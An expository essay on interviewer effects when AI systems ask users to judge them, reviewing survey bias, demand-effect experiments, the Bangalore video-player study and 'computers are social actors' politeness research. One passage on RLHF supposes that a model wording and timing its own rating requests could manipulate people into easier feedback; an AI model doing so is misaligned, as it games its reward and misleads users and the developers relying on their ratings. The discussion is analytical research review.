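# Interviewer effects when AI systems ask people to judge them

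## What is an interviewer effect, and when is an AI the interviewer?

An interviewer effect is any change in people's answers caused by who or what asks the questions. Survey researchers have measured these effects since at least the early 1960s, because a poll may record what people will tell a particular interviewer rather than what they think. The same problem now arises with AI, because companies that build AI systems find out what people want partly by having the systems ask them. In some products, the system asks people to judge the system itself.

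Suppose a chatbot rewrites someone's job application letter and then asks, "How did I do?" The user finds the letter stiff and rather long, but types "great, thanks" and closes the window. If a friend had asked that evening whether the chatbot was any good at letters, the user might well have said "so-so".

In that exchange, one system fills three roles that surveys normally separate. It asks the question, it is the subject of the judgement, and it may later be trained on the answer, since the developer can use the conversation to train the same model or its successor. A pollster who asks about a politician fills only the first role. A waiter who asks about the service fills the first two, but the reply does not change the waiter the way training changes a model. A self-evaluation request, in which an AI system asks someone to judge its own conduct, always combines the first two roles. Whether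 the answer is also used for training depends on the product.

### How an asker changes an answer

Survey researchers use "interviewer effect" more broadly than a discussion of AI feedback needs. The research synthesis *Explaining Interviewer Effects* covers the role of human interviewers in every stage of a survey, from sample coverage and recruitment to data processing. For AI systems, the interviewer's effect on people's answers matters most.

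Much of that literature deals with interviewer variance, the differences between interviewers in the answers they obtain. Analysts can find variance fairly easily by comparing one interviewer's results with another's, but this comparison does not reveal an error that all the interviewers share. Finding a shared error usually requires independent knowledge of the true answer, which few studies have. This is a problem for studying chatbots, because a chatbot that asks a million people the same question resembles a single interviewer conducting a million interviews, with no other interviewer for comparison.

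Several tendencies can cause an interviewer effect. One is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good or that fit a social norm. For example, a patient might tell her dentist that she flosses every day to protect her own reputation, rather than to spare the dentist's feelings.

Politeness bias is the tendency to give answers that please the person asking or spare their feelings. For example, a man with a bad haircut might tell the hairdresser it looks lovely but complain about it to everyone else. Some researchers treat politeness as a form of social desirability, since sparing people's feelings is itself a norm. Separating the two helps with AI feedback because people may want to look good to any audience, but they have most reason to spare the asker when the asker has a stake in the answer, as when an AI asks people to evaluate it.

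A demand effect is a change in answers that occurs because respondents guess what the researchers hope to find. For example, shoppers at a taste-test stall in one cola brand's colours can guess which cup the organisers want them to choose. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement or accept a proposed summary regardless of what it says. A customer who says yes when a repair company's agent asks, "So you were happy with the visit?" might also have said yes if asked, "So the visit took longer than you expected?"

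One short answer can contain several of these. The "great, thanks" in the opening example might be kindness to the chatbot, a wish to seem easy to deal with, or haste, and nobody can tell which from the answer alone. To find out, an experimenter has to change one thing, such as who is asking, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answers change.

All four definitions come from research on people questioning people. Whether people extend the same courtesies to a machine has to be tested. The "computers are social actors" (CASA) hypothesis holds that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to machines without thinking about it. Its best-known support on this point comes from experiments published in 1999, in which people rated a desktop computer more favourably when that computer itself asked for the rating. Applying the idea to a current chatbot is an inference until someone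 tests it on one.

### Error that averages out and error that does not

Suppose a thousand users would give a chatbot an average of 3 stars out of 5 if nothing distorted their ratings. But some misread the scale, some are in a bad mood, and some select the wrong star. These random errors raise ratings about as often as they lower them, so they largely cancel in the average of a thousand ratings and almost entirely in the average of a million.

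Now suppose that a third of the users, none of them already at the top of the scale, add one star because the chatbot itself asked. The average is then about 3.33. With a million users, the margin of uncertainty would be smaller, but the average would still be wrong by the same amount. This kind of error is called bias, and collecting more of the same data does not remove it.

Developers who pool human judgements assume that most of the error is random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions under which this assumption is reasonable: the people judging share an understanding of what they are judging, they hold fairly stable views about it, and the interface records those views without systematic distortion. Disagreement is then mostly random error, and pooling recovers the signal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues think many tasks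 plausibly meet these conditions, particularly those where one answer is clearly better than the other.

Rating errors seem less likely to cancel out in value-laden tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from two existing datasets of human judgements. This reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistency is systematic and directional. The finding is about raters' consistency and does not isolate the effect of who asked them. But it undercuts the assumption that errors in this kind of data cancel out, and interviewer effects would not cancel out either.

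### How an answer trains a model

Preference data are human ratings, comparisons or stated wishes that developers use to train or steer an AI model, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that RLHF is appealing because developers can use human judgements as the target instead of writing a precise formula for success, which would be very hard for something like a helpful reply.

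First, people compare or rate a model's outputs. The developer uses those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will approve of. The main model then produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because people cannot score every answer that training generates. Some developers now skip the reward model and train on the preferences directly, but the training target still comes from people's judgements.

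A reward model learns from the verdicts people record, which may differ from the ones they privately hold. If users reliably add a star when a chatbot asks nicely, the data don't distinguish that star from one given for good work. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that subtle biases in preference data pass easily to the finished model, and gives the example of raters whose choice depends too much on how an answer begins. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), says that human judgements vary with instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue, demographics and interface design. The list does not include who is asking, though interface design comes close.

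Kaufmann and colleagues note that training on human feedback may give a system an incentive to manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, though this pitfall is disputed. A model that words and times its own rating requests has more ways to do this than a model whose answers are only shown to a rater. This argument is based on incentives, not on observations of any deployed product.

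### Who asks, and about whom

Human judgements reach developers through several channels, and the asker differs a good deal from one to the next.

| Channel | Who asks | What people judge | What the respondent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side comparisons by paid raters | The developer or a contractor, through written instructions | Two answers to the same prompt | That judging is the job; not necessarily which model wrote what |
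| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons | The company's interface, silently | One answer | That this is feedback; perhaps not how much of the conversation goes with it |
| Robots that run their own evaluation | The robot | The robot's own behaviour | That the robot is asking about itself |
| Interviews by an AI | A language model | AI in general, sometimes the interviewer's own model family | That an AI is asking |
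| Rating requests inside a chat | The product's interface, or the model in its own words | The conversation just finished | That the system is the subject; less clearly, who will read the reply |

Of all the channels, paid comparison is the one in which the judged model is least involved in the asking. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) is a good example. The rater reads a prompt and two chatbot responses, labelled A and B, and moves a slider from 1 (A is much better) to 8 (B is much better). There is no midpoint, so a rater who sees a tie must still lean slightly one way with a 4 or a 5. "Helpful" means whatever the rater personally finds more useful. Neither chatbot requests anything, and any politeness the rater felt towards A would presumably extend to B and cancel out. The instructions can still produce a demand effect, and the rater may still want to please an employer.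 But there is no risk of a model prompting the rater to praise it, and most paid comparison data are collected in roughly this way.

Developers continue to rely on such work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models, the company hires workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms over eleven months. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate fixed answers, so many raters may have talked with the model they were judging. Someone who has chatted with a model for half an hour may feel differently about giving it a low rating. It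 is harder to establish how much training data comes from contractors and how much from users. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a company statement that lists both paid contractors and consenting users as sources but doesn't give their shares.

The thumbs buttons under a chatbot's answers let users react without being asked an explicit question, and most of the distortion probably comes from which users choose to do so. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of these features, describes how they let people who had long figured only passively in training data take part in a model's development by volunteering feedback. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that when a ChatGPT user gives feedback, the company may train on the entire associated conversation, even if that user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for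 model training?* describes a similar rule for its commercial products, where the company does not train on customers' conversations by default but may do so after someone presses a thumbs button.

Some products also interrupt the user with a comparison. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its workbench for developers, says that users may occasionally see two responses side by side and be asked to choose one. ChatGPT has done the same, and a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *Stupid Feature*, quotes the request: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." The writer objected that the two answers were sometimes practically identical and at other times both wrong. Another user, in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, reported deleting the chat whenever the request appeared. Two complaints are little evidence about other users, but they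 show how a forced choice can produce an answer that reflects hardly any preference. The request states its purpose, which is an ingredient of a demand effect, but the quoted wording doesn't hint at which response to choose.

In laboratory studies, a humanoid robot has held a short conversation with a respondent and then itself presented the questions for rating that conversation. Because respondents face the robot they are judging, this setting is good for testing politeness towards machines but poor for finding out how good the robot is. Respondents can also be wrong about whether they are dealing with a machine, since in some studies a hidden human operator controls the robot's speech and movement. These ratings are usually collected for research, so the learning role is often missing.

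An AI interviewer is a language model that asks set questions and improvises follow-up questions. A follow-up that asks the respondent to explain or expand an answer is a probe. Anthropic (2025) used its model Claude this way to interview 1,250 professionals about AI at work. The topic was wider than Claude's own conduct, so most of such an interview is not a self-evaluation request in the strict sense, although the interviewer is itself an AI. Anthropic says it will use the responses from interviews that Claude users completed in December 2025 to improve its models and services, as well as for research.

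Rating requests inside a chat come closest to "How did I do?", and current products handle them differently. Fin is a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom. According to the help page for Fin, the business that installs it can set a satisfaction survey to appear after a customer goes quiet, when a human colleague takes over, or 30 seconds after the customer writes something like "Yes, that helped". Surveying people just after they have expressed satisfaction will bias the results no matter who asks, so a high score from that setting combines a selection effect with any politeness. The customer picks from five options, from "terrible" to "amazing", according to Intercom's *Submit a CSAT rating*. Intercom's *Fin Agent CSAT Requested Event* describes the survey as a set of options with no message attached, so the language model does not compose the request.

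Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asks its users "How is Claude doing this session?" The third person slightly separates the asker from the thing being judged, though it is unclear whether users notice. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, a reply records only the rating, and the company cannot train its models on replies to this survey or on the session transcript that users can choose to share afterwards. Politeness could therefore inflate satisfaction ratings without directly affecting Claude's training, but it could still mislead people who use those ratings to make product decisions.

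The chatbot in the opening example asks its question in its reply rather than in a survey, so the user's "great, thanks" becomes an ordinary line of the conversation. OpenAI says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, and Anthropic trains new models on consumer conversations when the user's setting allows it. Neither company explains on its page whether training treats such a line as a verdict on the work. If it does, the same system asks for the judgment, is judged, and learns from the answer, and there is no rating form that anyone could later check for the bias.

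## How much do answers change when a human interviewer asks?

The effect of a human interviewer ranges from no measurable change in answers to a reversed verdict. In several large online experiments, telling people what the researchers expected did not detectably change their answers. On a street in Bangalore, most rickshaw drivers who stated a preference chose the visibly worse of two videos after a foreign researcher told them it was running on her own player. A chatbot that asks "How did I do?" resembles both situations in some ways, so it matters why the results differ.

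### Differences between interviewers

Even when people are assigned to interviewers at random, the average answers each interviewer records will differ a little, because each interviewer meets different people. Only the difference beyond that counts as interviewer variance. It can arise, for example, when one interviewer rushes through the questions while another lets people talk long enough to change their minds.

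Statisticians use ρ (the Greek letter rho) for the share of the total variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. If it makes no difference which interviewer a person gets, ρ is 0. If everyone who talks to the same interviewer gives the same answer, while different interviewers get different answers, ρ is 1. The statistician Leslie Kish used ρ to calculate a "design effect", the factor by which this clustering multiplies the variance of a survey average:

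design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of interviews each interviewer conducts. Schnell and Kreuter, in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, quote the formula from Kish's 1965 textbook. The formula applies to any clustered sample, such as one that includes groups of people who live on the same street. If one interviewer questions 50 people, their answers share a little error, so they carry less information than 50 independent answers.

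Median values of ρ are typically below 0.02, according to Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, though values for particular questions run from 0.001 to 0.20 and higher. A ρ of 0.02 sounds negligible. But with 50 interviews each, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the variance almost doubles and the standard error grows by about 40%. For a survey of 1,000 people in which half answer yes, the formula gives these results:

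| ρ | Design effect with 50 interviews each | Independent answers that would be equally informative | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 0.001 | 1.05 | 953 | ±3.2 points |
| 0.02 | 1.98 | 505 | ±4.4 points |
| 0.20 | 10.80 | 93 | ±10.2 points |

Adding respondents only partly solves the problem. If σ² is the variance of individual answers, n the number of respondents and k the number of interviewers, the variance of the average is σ²(1 − ρ)/n + σ²ρ/k. More respondents shrink only the first term. Shrinking the second requires more interviewers, which is impossible when one AI conducts every interview.

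ρ is hard to measure in face-to-face surveys because an interviewer often works in a single area, where neighbours tend to resemble each other anyway. A cluster of similar answers may reflect the neighbourhood, the interviewer or both. Researchers can separate the two by sending several interviewers into each area and randomly assigning respondents to them, but this increases travel costs. Survey guidelines from the University of Michigan report that interviewers may contribute even more than geography.

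The type of question and its position matter too. *What Types of Survey Questions are Prone to Interviewer Effects?* (2025) analysed about 29,000 values of ρ from 28 countries in the face-to-face European Social Survey. Interviewers affected answers more when questions were about attitudes or other non-factual matters, and when they came late in the questionnaire. "How satisfied are you with this assistant?" is an attitude question, and it usually comes at the end.

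Survey organisations try to keep ρ low by standardising the interview. Interviewers read each question exactly as written, record the answer as given, and follow up unclear answers without suggesting a reply. Standardisation cannot change an interviewer's age, sex, race or voice, and Olson and colleagues point out that such fixed characteristics can bias answers even when ρ is small.

### Who is asking, and who can hear the answer

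*"Yours is Better!"* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) summarises a review of American public health surveys, which found that interviewers' race, ethnicity and gender affected answers. The bias seemed most likely when questions concerned attitudes to such characteristics, or sensitive behaviour. A man may give a more egalitarian answer about housework to a woman than to another man, but he has little reason to change his answer about what he had for breakfast.

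Human interviewers don't always draw more favorable answers. In one Kenyan study that Dell and colleagues cite, respondents admitted they had lied to interviewers who were strangers, because nobody in the community knew the interviewers and their motives seemed suspect. An outsider may meet more deference in one place and more suspicion in another, so a correction developed in one country could make answers from another less accurate.

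An interviewer's identity may also matter less when the interviewer is not there. In an experiment in Sierra Leone, the presence of a white foreigner changed how much people gave away in a money-sharing game. When researchers changed only the investigator's apparent race and gender in an online consent form, they found no discernible effect on the results of the experiments that followed. The settings and tasks were too different to compare directly, but a name on a form is clearly a weaker cue to someone's identity than their presence in the room.

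Respondents may also adjust their answers just because someone can hear them. ICMA's *Social desirability bias and mode effect* reports a Pew Research Center comparison of telephone and web surveys. The share of people who said they were satisfied with their family life was 18 percentage points higher by telephone, and the share who said gay and lesbian people face a lot of discrimination was 14 points higher. These gaps are large for a change in the method of asking, but they do not show which answers were true, because there is no record of how satisfied someone is with their family.

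Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked recent graduates about their academic past, including things people might prefer to leave out. They randomly assigned each respondent to a human interviewer on the telephone, an automated voice system or a web questionnaire, then checked the answers against university records. People on the web admitted more than people talking to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate, so the extra admissions were not just a different style of answering. Results for the automated voice system fell in between.

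*Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection* examined an alumni survey that used the same three methods and had records. Some people dropped out when the survey moved them from the first telephone call to the automated voice or the website. For some questions, the bias from losing them offset the gain in honesty from the more private methods. A developer who replaces a chatbot's spoken question with a link to a private form could face the same trade-off.

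Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan reached a similar view of the motive in their 2007 review, *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*. They concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends heavily on the situation, because people edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble with someone else who might find out. This is social desirability bias rather than politeness bias, since the interviewer had no stake in the graduates' grades.

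### Judging the interviewer's own product

Interviewers have a stake in the answers when they ask about their own work. In patient satisfaction surveys at Indonesian health centres where government workers collected the ratings, patients' reluctance to criticise made the results less useful. The researchers suggested asking patients what had happened during a visit instead of what they thought of it.

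Dell and colleagues tested the problem directly, in probably the closest human parallel to a self-evaluation request. In the summer of 2011, they interviewed 250 rickshaw drivers and 200 students at an elite scientific institute, all men, in Bangalore. Each man watched a 21-second clip of a popular local music video on two identical smartphones, one after the other, and said which looked better or whether they looked the same.

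Before playing the clips, the interviewer said she was trying to improve video players, pointed to one of the two phones, and said, "this phone uses my new player". She also asked for an honest opinion. The order of the phones was random, so a preference for whichever clip came first could not have produced the result.

The two interviewers were both female graduate students. One was a white, English-speaking foreigner who had been in Bangalore for about a month. The other was Indian, had grown up in the neighbourhood and spoke the local language, Kannada. The drivers spoke limited English, so the local interviewer also translated for the foreigner.

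In a second experiment, the researchers made one clip clearly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and halving its frame rate. To check that people could see the difference, they first showed both clips to some of the men without linking either to the interviewer. With other men, the interviewer said the degraded clip was her own. Each row below covers 50 men.

| Clips | Respondents | Interviewer who claimed a clip | Chose her clip | Chose the other | Saw no difference |
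|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Drivers | Foreign, with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Identical | Drivers | Local | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Identical | Students | Foreign | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Identical | Students | Local | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| Hers degraded | Drivers | Foreign, with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Hers degraded | Drivers | Local | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Hers degraded | Students | Foreign | 10 | 38 | 2 |
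| One degraded | Drivers | Nobody | 4 (the degraded clip) | 38 | 8 |
| One degraded | Students | Nobody | 1 (the degraded clip) | 47 | 2 |

When the clips were identical, 103 of the 200 men preferred the interviewer's, 41 preferred the other, and only 56 correctly said there was no difference. The men who chose a clip favored the interviewer's by about 2.5 to 1 overall, by 5 to 1 when the foreigner questioned drivers, and by between 1.7 and 2.3 to 1 in the other three groups. The overall preference is far too large to be chance, but the differences between groups are less certain. Among drivers, the foreigner's advantage over the local interviewer was not statistically significant.

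The difference between interviewers was only just significant with the degraded video (p = 0.049). Drivers who spoke to the local woman mostly preferred the better video, while those who spoke to the foreigner chose the degraded one by 27 to 19. That margin could be chance, so the experiment does not prove that most such drivers would prefer the degraded video. But they clearly chose it more often than drivers in the neutral condition, where only 4 of 50 did. A researcher who had sent only the foreigner would have had no way of knowing that her product was worse.

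When the foreigner claimed the worse clip, the odds of choosing it (the number who chose it divided by the number who chose the better one) rose about twelvefold among students and thirteenfold among drivers. The student figure is very imprecise because it depends on a single man in the neutral condition, where almost all the students chose the better clip. The students look much harder to sway than the drivers, since 38 of 50 still chose the better clip after the foreigner's claim. But they may simply have been surer of what they saw, so it would be rash to conclude that educated respondents are immune.

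It is less clear whether the men were being polite. Many gave detailed reasons. One student who had watched two identical clips told the interviewer, "You are having a better frame rate", and went on to praise the resolution. Another hoped his answer was honest enough and said, "please don't be cross with me if it wasn't the right one". Dell and colleagues think many respondents really believed the interviewer's player was better and found reasons to match. That is plausible, but someone who praised the player out of politeness would also need a reason when asked why, and the men gave their reasons to the same woman. Asking them again in private would have helped separate politeness from a real change in what they saw.

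The word "new" may also have influenced the answers. If a computer scientist says that one phone has a new player and the two clips look much alike, guessing that the new one is better is a reasonable inference and need not be a courtesy. This could explain part of the preference in every group, but not why the preference was stronger when the foreigner used the same script. The translator might help explain that difference, because the driver faced two people when the foreigner asked and only one when the local woman asked. The foreigner's status and the extra listener could each have contributed. There was also only one interviewer of each kind, so some of the difference may have come from the two individuals.

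Even with these doubts, the study shows that sincerely asking people to be honest does little to ensure honest answers when they know whose work they are judging. It also shows that a detailed explanation doesn't guarantee an accurate judgement, so follow-up questions may not reveal what people really think.

### Telling people what the study hopes to find

The men in Bangalore could easily tell which answer would please the interviewer. Psychologists have worried about such cues at least since 1962, when Martin Orne described the "demand characteristics" of an experiment as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". Orne had found participants so obliging that they kept doing pages of pointless additions for hours, even when told to tear up each page after finishing it. He argued that people this obliging would also try to be good subjects by working out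 what the experimenter hoped to find and helping to find it.

Some later evidence supported him. In *The good-subject effect* (2008), participants who knew a study's hypothesis tended to respond in ways that confirmed it, though this depended on what they thought of the experiment and the experimenter. The results also suggested that asking participants afterwards whether they knew or suspected anything may not reveal it, so researchers cannot rely on that question to exclude the people affected.

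Researchers usually cannot observe what participants have guessed the researcher wants, so *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, proposes pressuring them on purpose. In the dictator game, for example, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. The researcher tells one group that participants are expected to give more than they normally would, and tells another group that they are expected to give less. Suppose the first group gives an average of $3.10 out of $10 and the second gives $2.90. If these explicit messages influence participants more than any hint in the ordinary instructions does, the average amount people would give without any pressure lies between those two figures.

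The method assumes that people on average go along with the researcher's wishes rather than defy them, and that the deliberate push is at least as strong as the hidden one. If the ordinary version of a study contains a stronger cue, such as the inventor standing in front of the respondent, a mild sentence about expectations will give bounds that are too narrow.

De Quidt and colleagues applied this to 11 standard economics tasks in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants. When they only stated an expectation, the gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and for most tasks it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap was widest, at 0.29, when people decided how much money to return to a partner who had trusted them with it. The researchers then tried a stronger message, telling participants "You will do us a favor" by doing more, or less,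 than they normally would. The average gap rose to 0.6 standard deviations, and in one task it exceeded 1.

If star ratings had a standard deviation of one star, a gap of 0.13 would be about an eighth of a star, and a gap of 0.6 would be more than half a star. Each gap is between a group pushed up and a group pushed down, so the distance from an undisturbed answer would normally be smaller. In a task where participants earned money for effort, de Quidt and colleagues estimated that participants valued pleasing the experimenter as much as a 20% increase in pay. The World Bank's blog post *More experimenter demand effects* adds that women responded more than men and that few people defied the request.

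Political scientists found that answers changed even less. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five well-known experimental designs with more than 12,000 online respondents. In one, people chose between news items from outlets with different political reputations. In another, they read an article that either did or did not stress free speech, then decided whether a white supremacist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Before each experiment, some respondents were told nothing about its purpose, some got a hint and some read the hypothesis. In some versions, different groups were given opposite hypotheses.

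Mummolo and Peterson measured how much the free-speech article raised support for the rally among people who knew the hypothesis, then subtracted the rise among people who did not. If respondents were helping to confirm the hypothesis, the result should have been positive. Across the designs, revealing the hypothesis made no reliable difference.

They then offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answering in line with the hypothesis. The bonus sometimes had the expected effect, but the average effect across all the experiments was still indistinguishable from zero. Many respondents may have been unable to answer as the hypothesis predicted. Even after being told the purpose explicitly, a sizeable share could not pick it from a short list a few minutes later.

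*Hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, suggests that demand effects may be missing online because respondents are barely reading. If so, demand effects are less of a concern in these surveys, but inattention could undermine almost everything else they measure. A user who has just spent an hour with a chatbot on a tax return is probably paying more attention than someone completing surveys for small payments, so the null result may not apply to that user.

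Inattention cannot be the full explanation, however. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 2,254 people. On average, learning the hypothesis clearly changed what participants believed the study was about, but it did not detectably change how they divided money, judged a moral dilemma or felt about a social group.

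Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, examined how much a dishonest researcher could change results by pushing participants in opposite directions in the two halves of an experiment. They tested four established economic findings with students in a laboratory and workers on two online platforms. The pressure never eliminated or reversed a real effect, though it created some false positives online. Because one of the three groups came to a laboratory, the small effects of this pressure are not limited to people alone at home.

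*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues about the hypothesis. The cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.31. But the effect varied widely. The prediction interval, the range in which a new result would be expected to fall, ran from 0.46 standard deviations away from the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it. So knowing the hypothesis probably makes people less likely to confirm it in some settings.

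The most recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the potential impact of these effects is limited, that good design normally deals with them, and that researchers can bound them when doubts remain. That seems fair for economics experiments. But good design in those experiments includes hiding the purpose and the experimenter's interests, and a system that asks people to judge its own work can hide neither.

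### Why both sets of results can hold

The Bangalore study and the online experiments used different kinds of pressure. Mummolo and Peterson's respondents learned what some researchers expected, while the men in Bangalore learned that the woman in front of them had made one of the products. Contradicting a hypothesis hurts nobody in particular, but criticising someone's work to her face might. The bounding experiments also suggest that the kind of pressure matters, even when the setting stays the same. Online participants hardly reacted to a stated expectation, but reacted several times as strongly when the researchers asked for a favour.

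A respondent in a typical survey experiment sees only one version of the material. To help the researcher confirm a hypothesis, they would have to guess what people with the other version saw and which answer would widen the gap between the two groups. Pleasing an inventor who asks about their own invention is much simpler, because the respondent only has to praise it. A person who asks aloud also gives off cues that a web page does not, which is why Mummolo and Peterson describe automated surveys as an unlikely place to find demand effects.

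How much people give up to please the interviewer also varies. They gave up nothing by choosing the interviewer's clip when the two were identical, and fewer chose it when it was visibly worse. This can't be the whole explanation, because people in the survey experiments could also change their opinions without giving anything up. But it suggests looking for politeness mainly where quality is hard to judge, such as when a user can't tell whether a chatbot's legal advice is sound.

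A chatbot's request that a user judge it shares features with both settings. As in the online surveys, the user types alone and can't see anyone look disappointed. As in Bangalore, the asker made the thing being judged, and it is obvious which answer is the nice one. Bangalore is the better guide if users treat the chatbot as someone whose feelings or interests count, and the online experiments are better if they treat it as a web form. Because these studies all involved human researchers, they can't establish how users treat a chatbot.

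The studies also measured different things. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether demand changes the difference between two conditions, so their test would not detect kindness that raises ratings equally in both. Suppose users privately rate one version of an assistant at 3.0 stars and another at 3.4, but add 0.3 to each when the assistant itself asks for the rating. The recorded ratings are 3.3 and 3.7. Both are too high, but the gap is still 0.4, so a developer can tell which version is better. If the weaker version asks more charmingly and users add 0.8 to its rating instead, its recorded rating is 3.8, and the developer picks the wrong one.

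## Do people judge a machine more kindly when it asks about itself?

In the best-known experiments, people judged a machine much more kindly when it asked about itself. Most later tests had more participants and found a smaller difference or none. The machines in all these studies were simpler than current chatbots.

### The 1999 experiments

In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) started from the familiar rule that someone who asks about themselves hears kinder answers than a third party who asks the same question. Reeves and Nass use their own book, *The Media Equation*, as an example. If either of them phoned a reader to ask about it, the reader would probably say it was fine, but might tell another caller something less generous. The 1999 experiments tested whether people are also kinder to a computer that asks about itself.

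*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) later repeated the procedure and describes each step. The participants in the original study were Stanford undergraduates with plenty of computer experience. The computer first acted as a tutor, showing each participant 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asking how much they already knew about each one. The researchers told participants that the computer was choosing facts to suit them, which made the session feel like an interaction, but everyone saw the same 20 facts.

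Participants then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. The computer told them all that they had got 8 right, whatever they had answered. It also displayed praise for its own teaching, which made it clear that a favourable opinion would be the polite one. After one question, for example, the screen stated that "this computer performed extremely well".

Finally, participants all rated the tutoring and scoring on the same 21 items, such as how helpful, friendly or accurate they had been. Ten people answered on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. To keep human touches to a minimum, the researchers gave the computer no face or voice and used "this computer" instead of "I" in its on-screen text.

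People who answered on the same computer gave it higher ratings than either of the other groups. On the overall index, they averaged 5.6, against 4.5 for people who answered on the other computer. Their answers were also more alike, with a typical standard deviation per item of 2.0, against 2.5 for those who used the other computer. Nass and colleagues read this as a further sign of politeness, because people telling the same white lie should differ less than people giving their real opinions. A second study, with 30 people and a computer that spoke, had the same outcome.

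The participants firmly denied that they had treated the computer socially. Reeves and Nass think such denials fit their theory. They argue that human brains evolved in a world where only people behaved in socially complex ways, so anything that acts socially triggers a social response before the person has thought about it. They say this applies to everyone, including technology experts, and the only exception they accept is that people can sometimes reason their way out of the response with effort. This is the strong form of the "computers are social actors" (CASA) hypothesis, which predicts that the effect should persist over time and in experienced users.

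### How large the effect was, and how certain

Researchers compare results from different rating scales with Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

In the 1999 comparison above, the gap was 1.1 points. The test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 within each group, so the gap was roughly 1.6 standard deviations (d = 1.6). Across the comparisons in the two studies, d ranged from 1.07 to 2.06. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the same-computer group gave a higher rating than about 86% of the other group at the low end of that range, and 98% at the high end. Psychologists conventionally treat a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, so these would be very large effects for a change as slight as moving to the next room.

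Small groups are one reason to doubt these findings. With ten people in each group, a difference has to reach about d = 0.94 to be statistically significant on a standard test. If the true effect were 0.3, the result would be significant only about one time in ten, and the estimate would then be at least three times too big, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

Two significant studies are harder to attribute to chance than one, and the effect may well have been substantial for the students and machines tested. But the same research group ran both studies. In 2003, the survey methodologists Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger criticised the evidence for its tiny samples, reliance on students and laboratory setting.

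### Agents, websites and phones

In an early test, Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people carried out seven tasks on a handheld computer or an early smartphone. They judged the device less kindly when it was present during the evaluation, listing fewer things they liked about it and more that they disliked. How well they had done on the tasks explained their opinions better than whether the device was present. The study doesn't support the idea that people are polite to a device that is present, but with 25 people spread over five devices, it is only weak evidence that they are rude to it.

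Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues (2009) used a much more human-looking machine in *Media Equation Revisited*. Their 63 participants talked for ten minutes with Max, a life-sized male figure on a screen. Max then asked some of them to evaluate him, while others filled in a paper questionnaire facing him and the rest filled one in elsewhere. The questionnaire had four scales: competence, friendliness, naturalness, and activity or dominance. People rated Max as more competent when he asked than when they answered on paper in front of him (d = 0.66), but no other difference was significant.

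One positive result among that many comparisons is weak evidence. With eight independent tests and no real effect, about a third of studies would still find at least one significant difference. The pattern is also odd if politeness was the cause. People in another room had the least reason to spare Max's feelings, so the gap should have been largest with them, but the only clear gap was with people who were still facing him.

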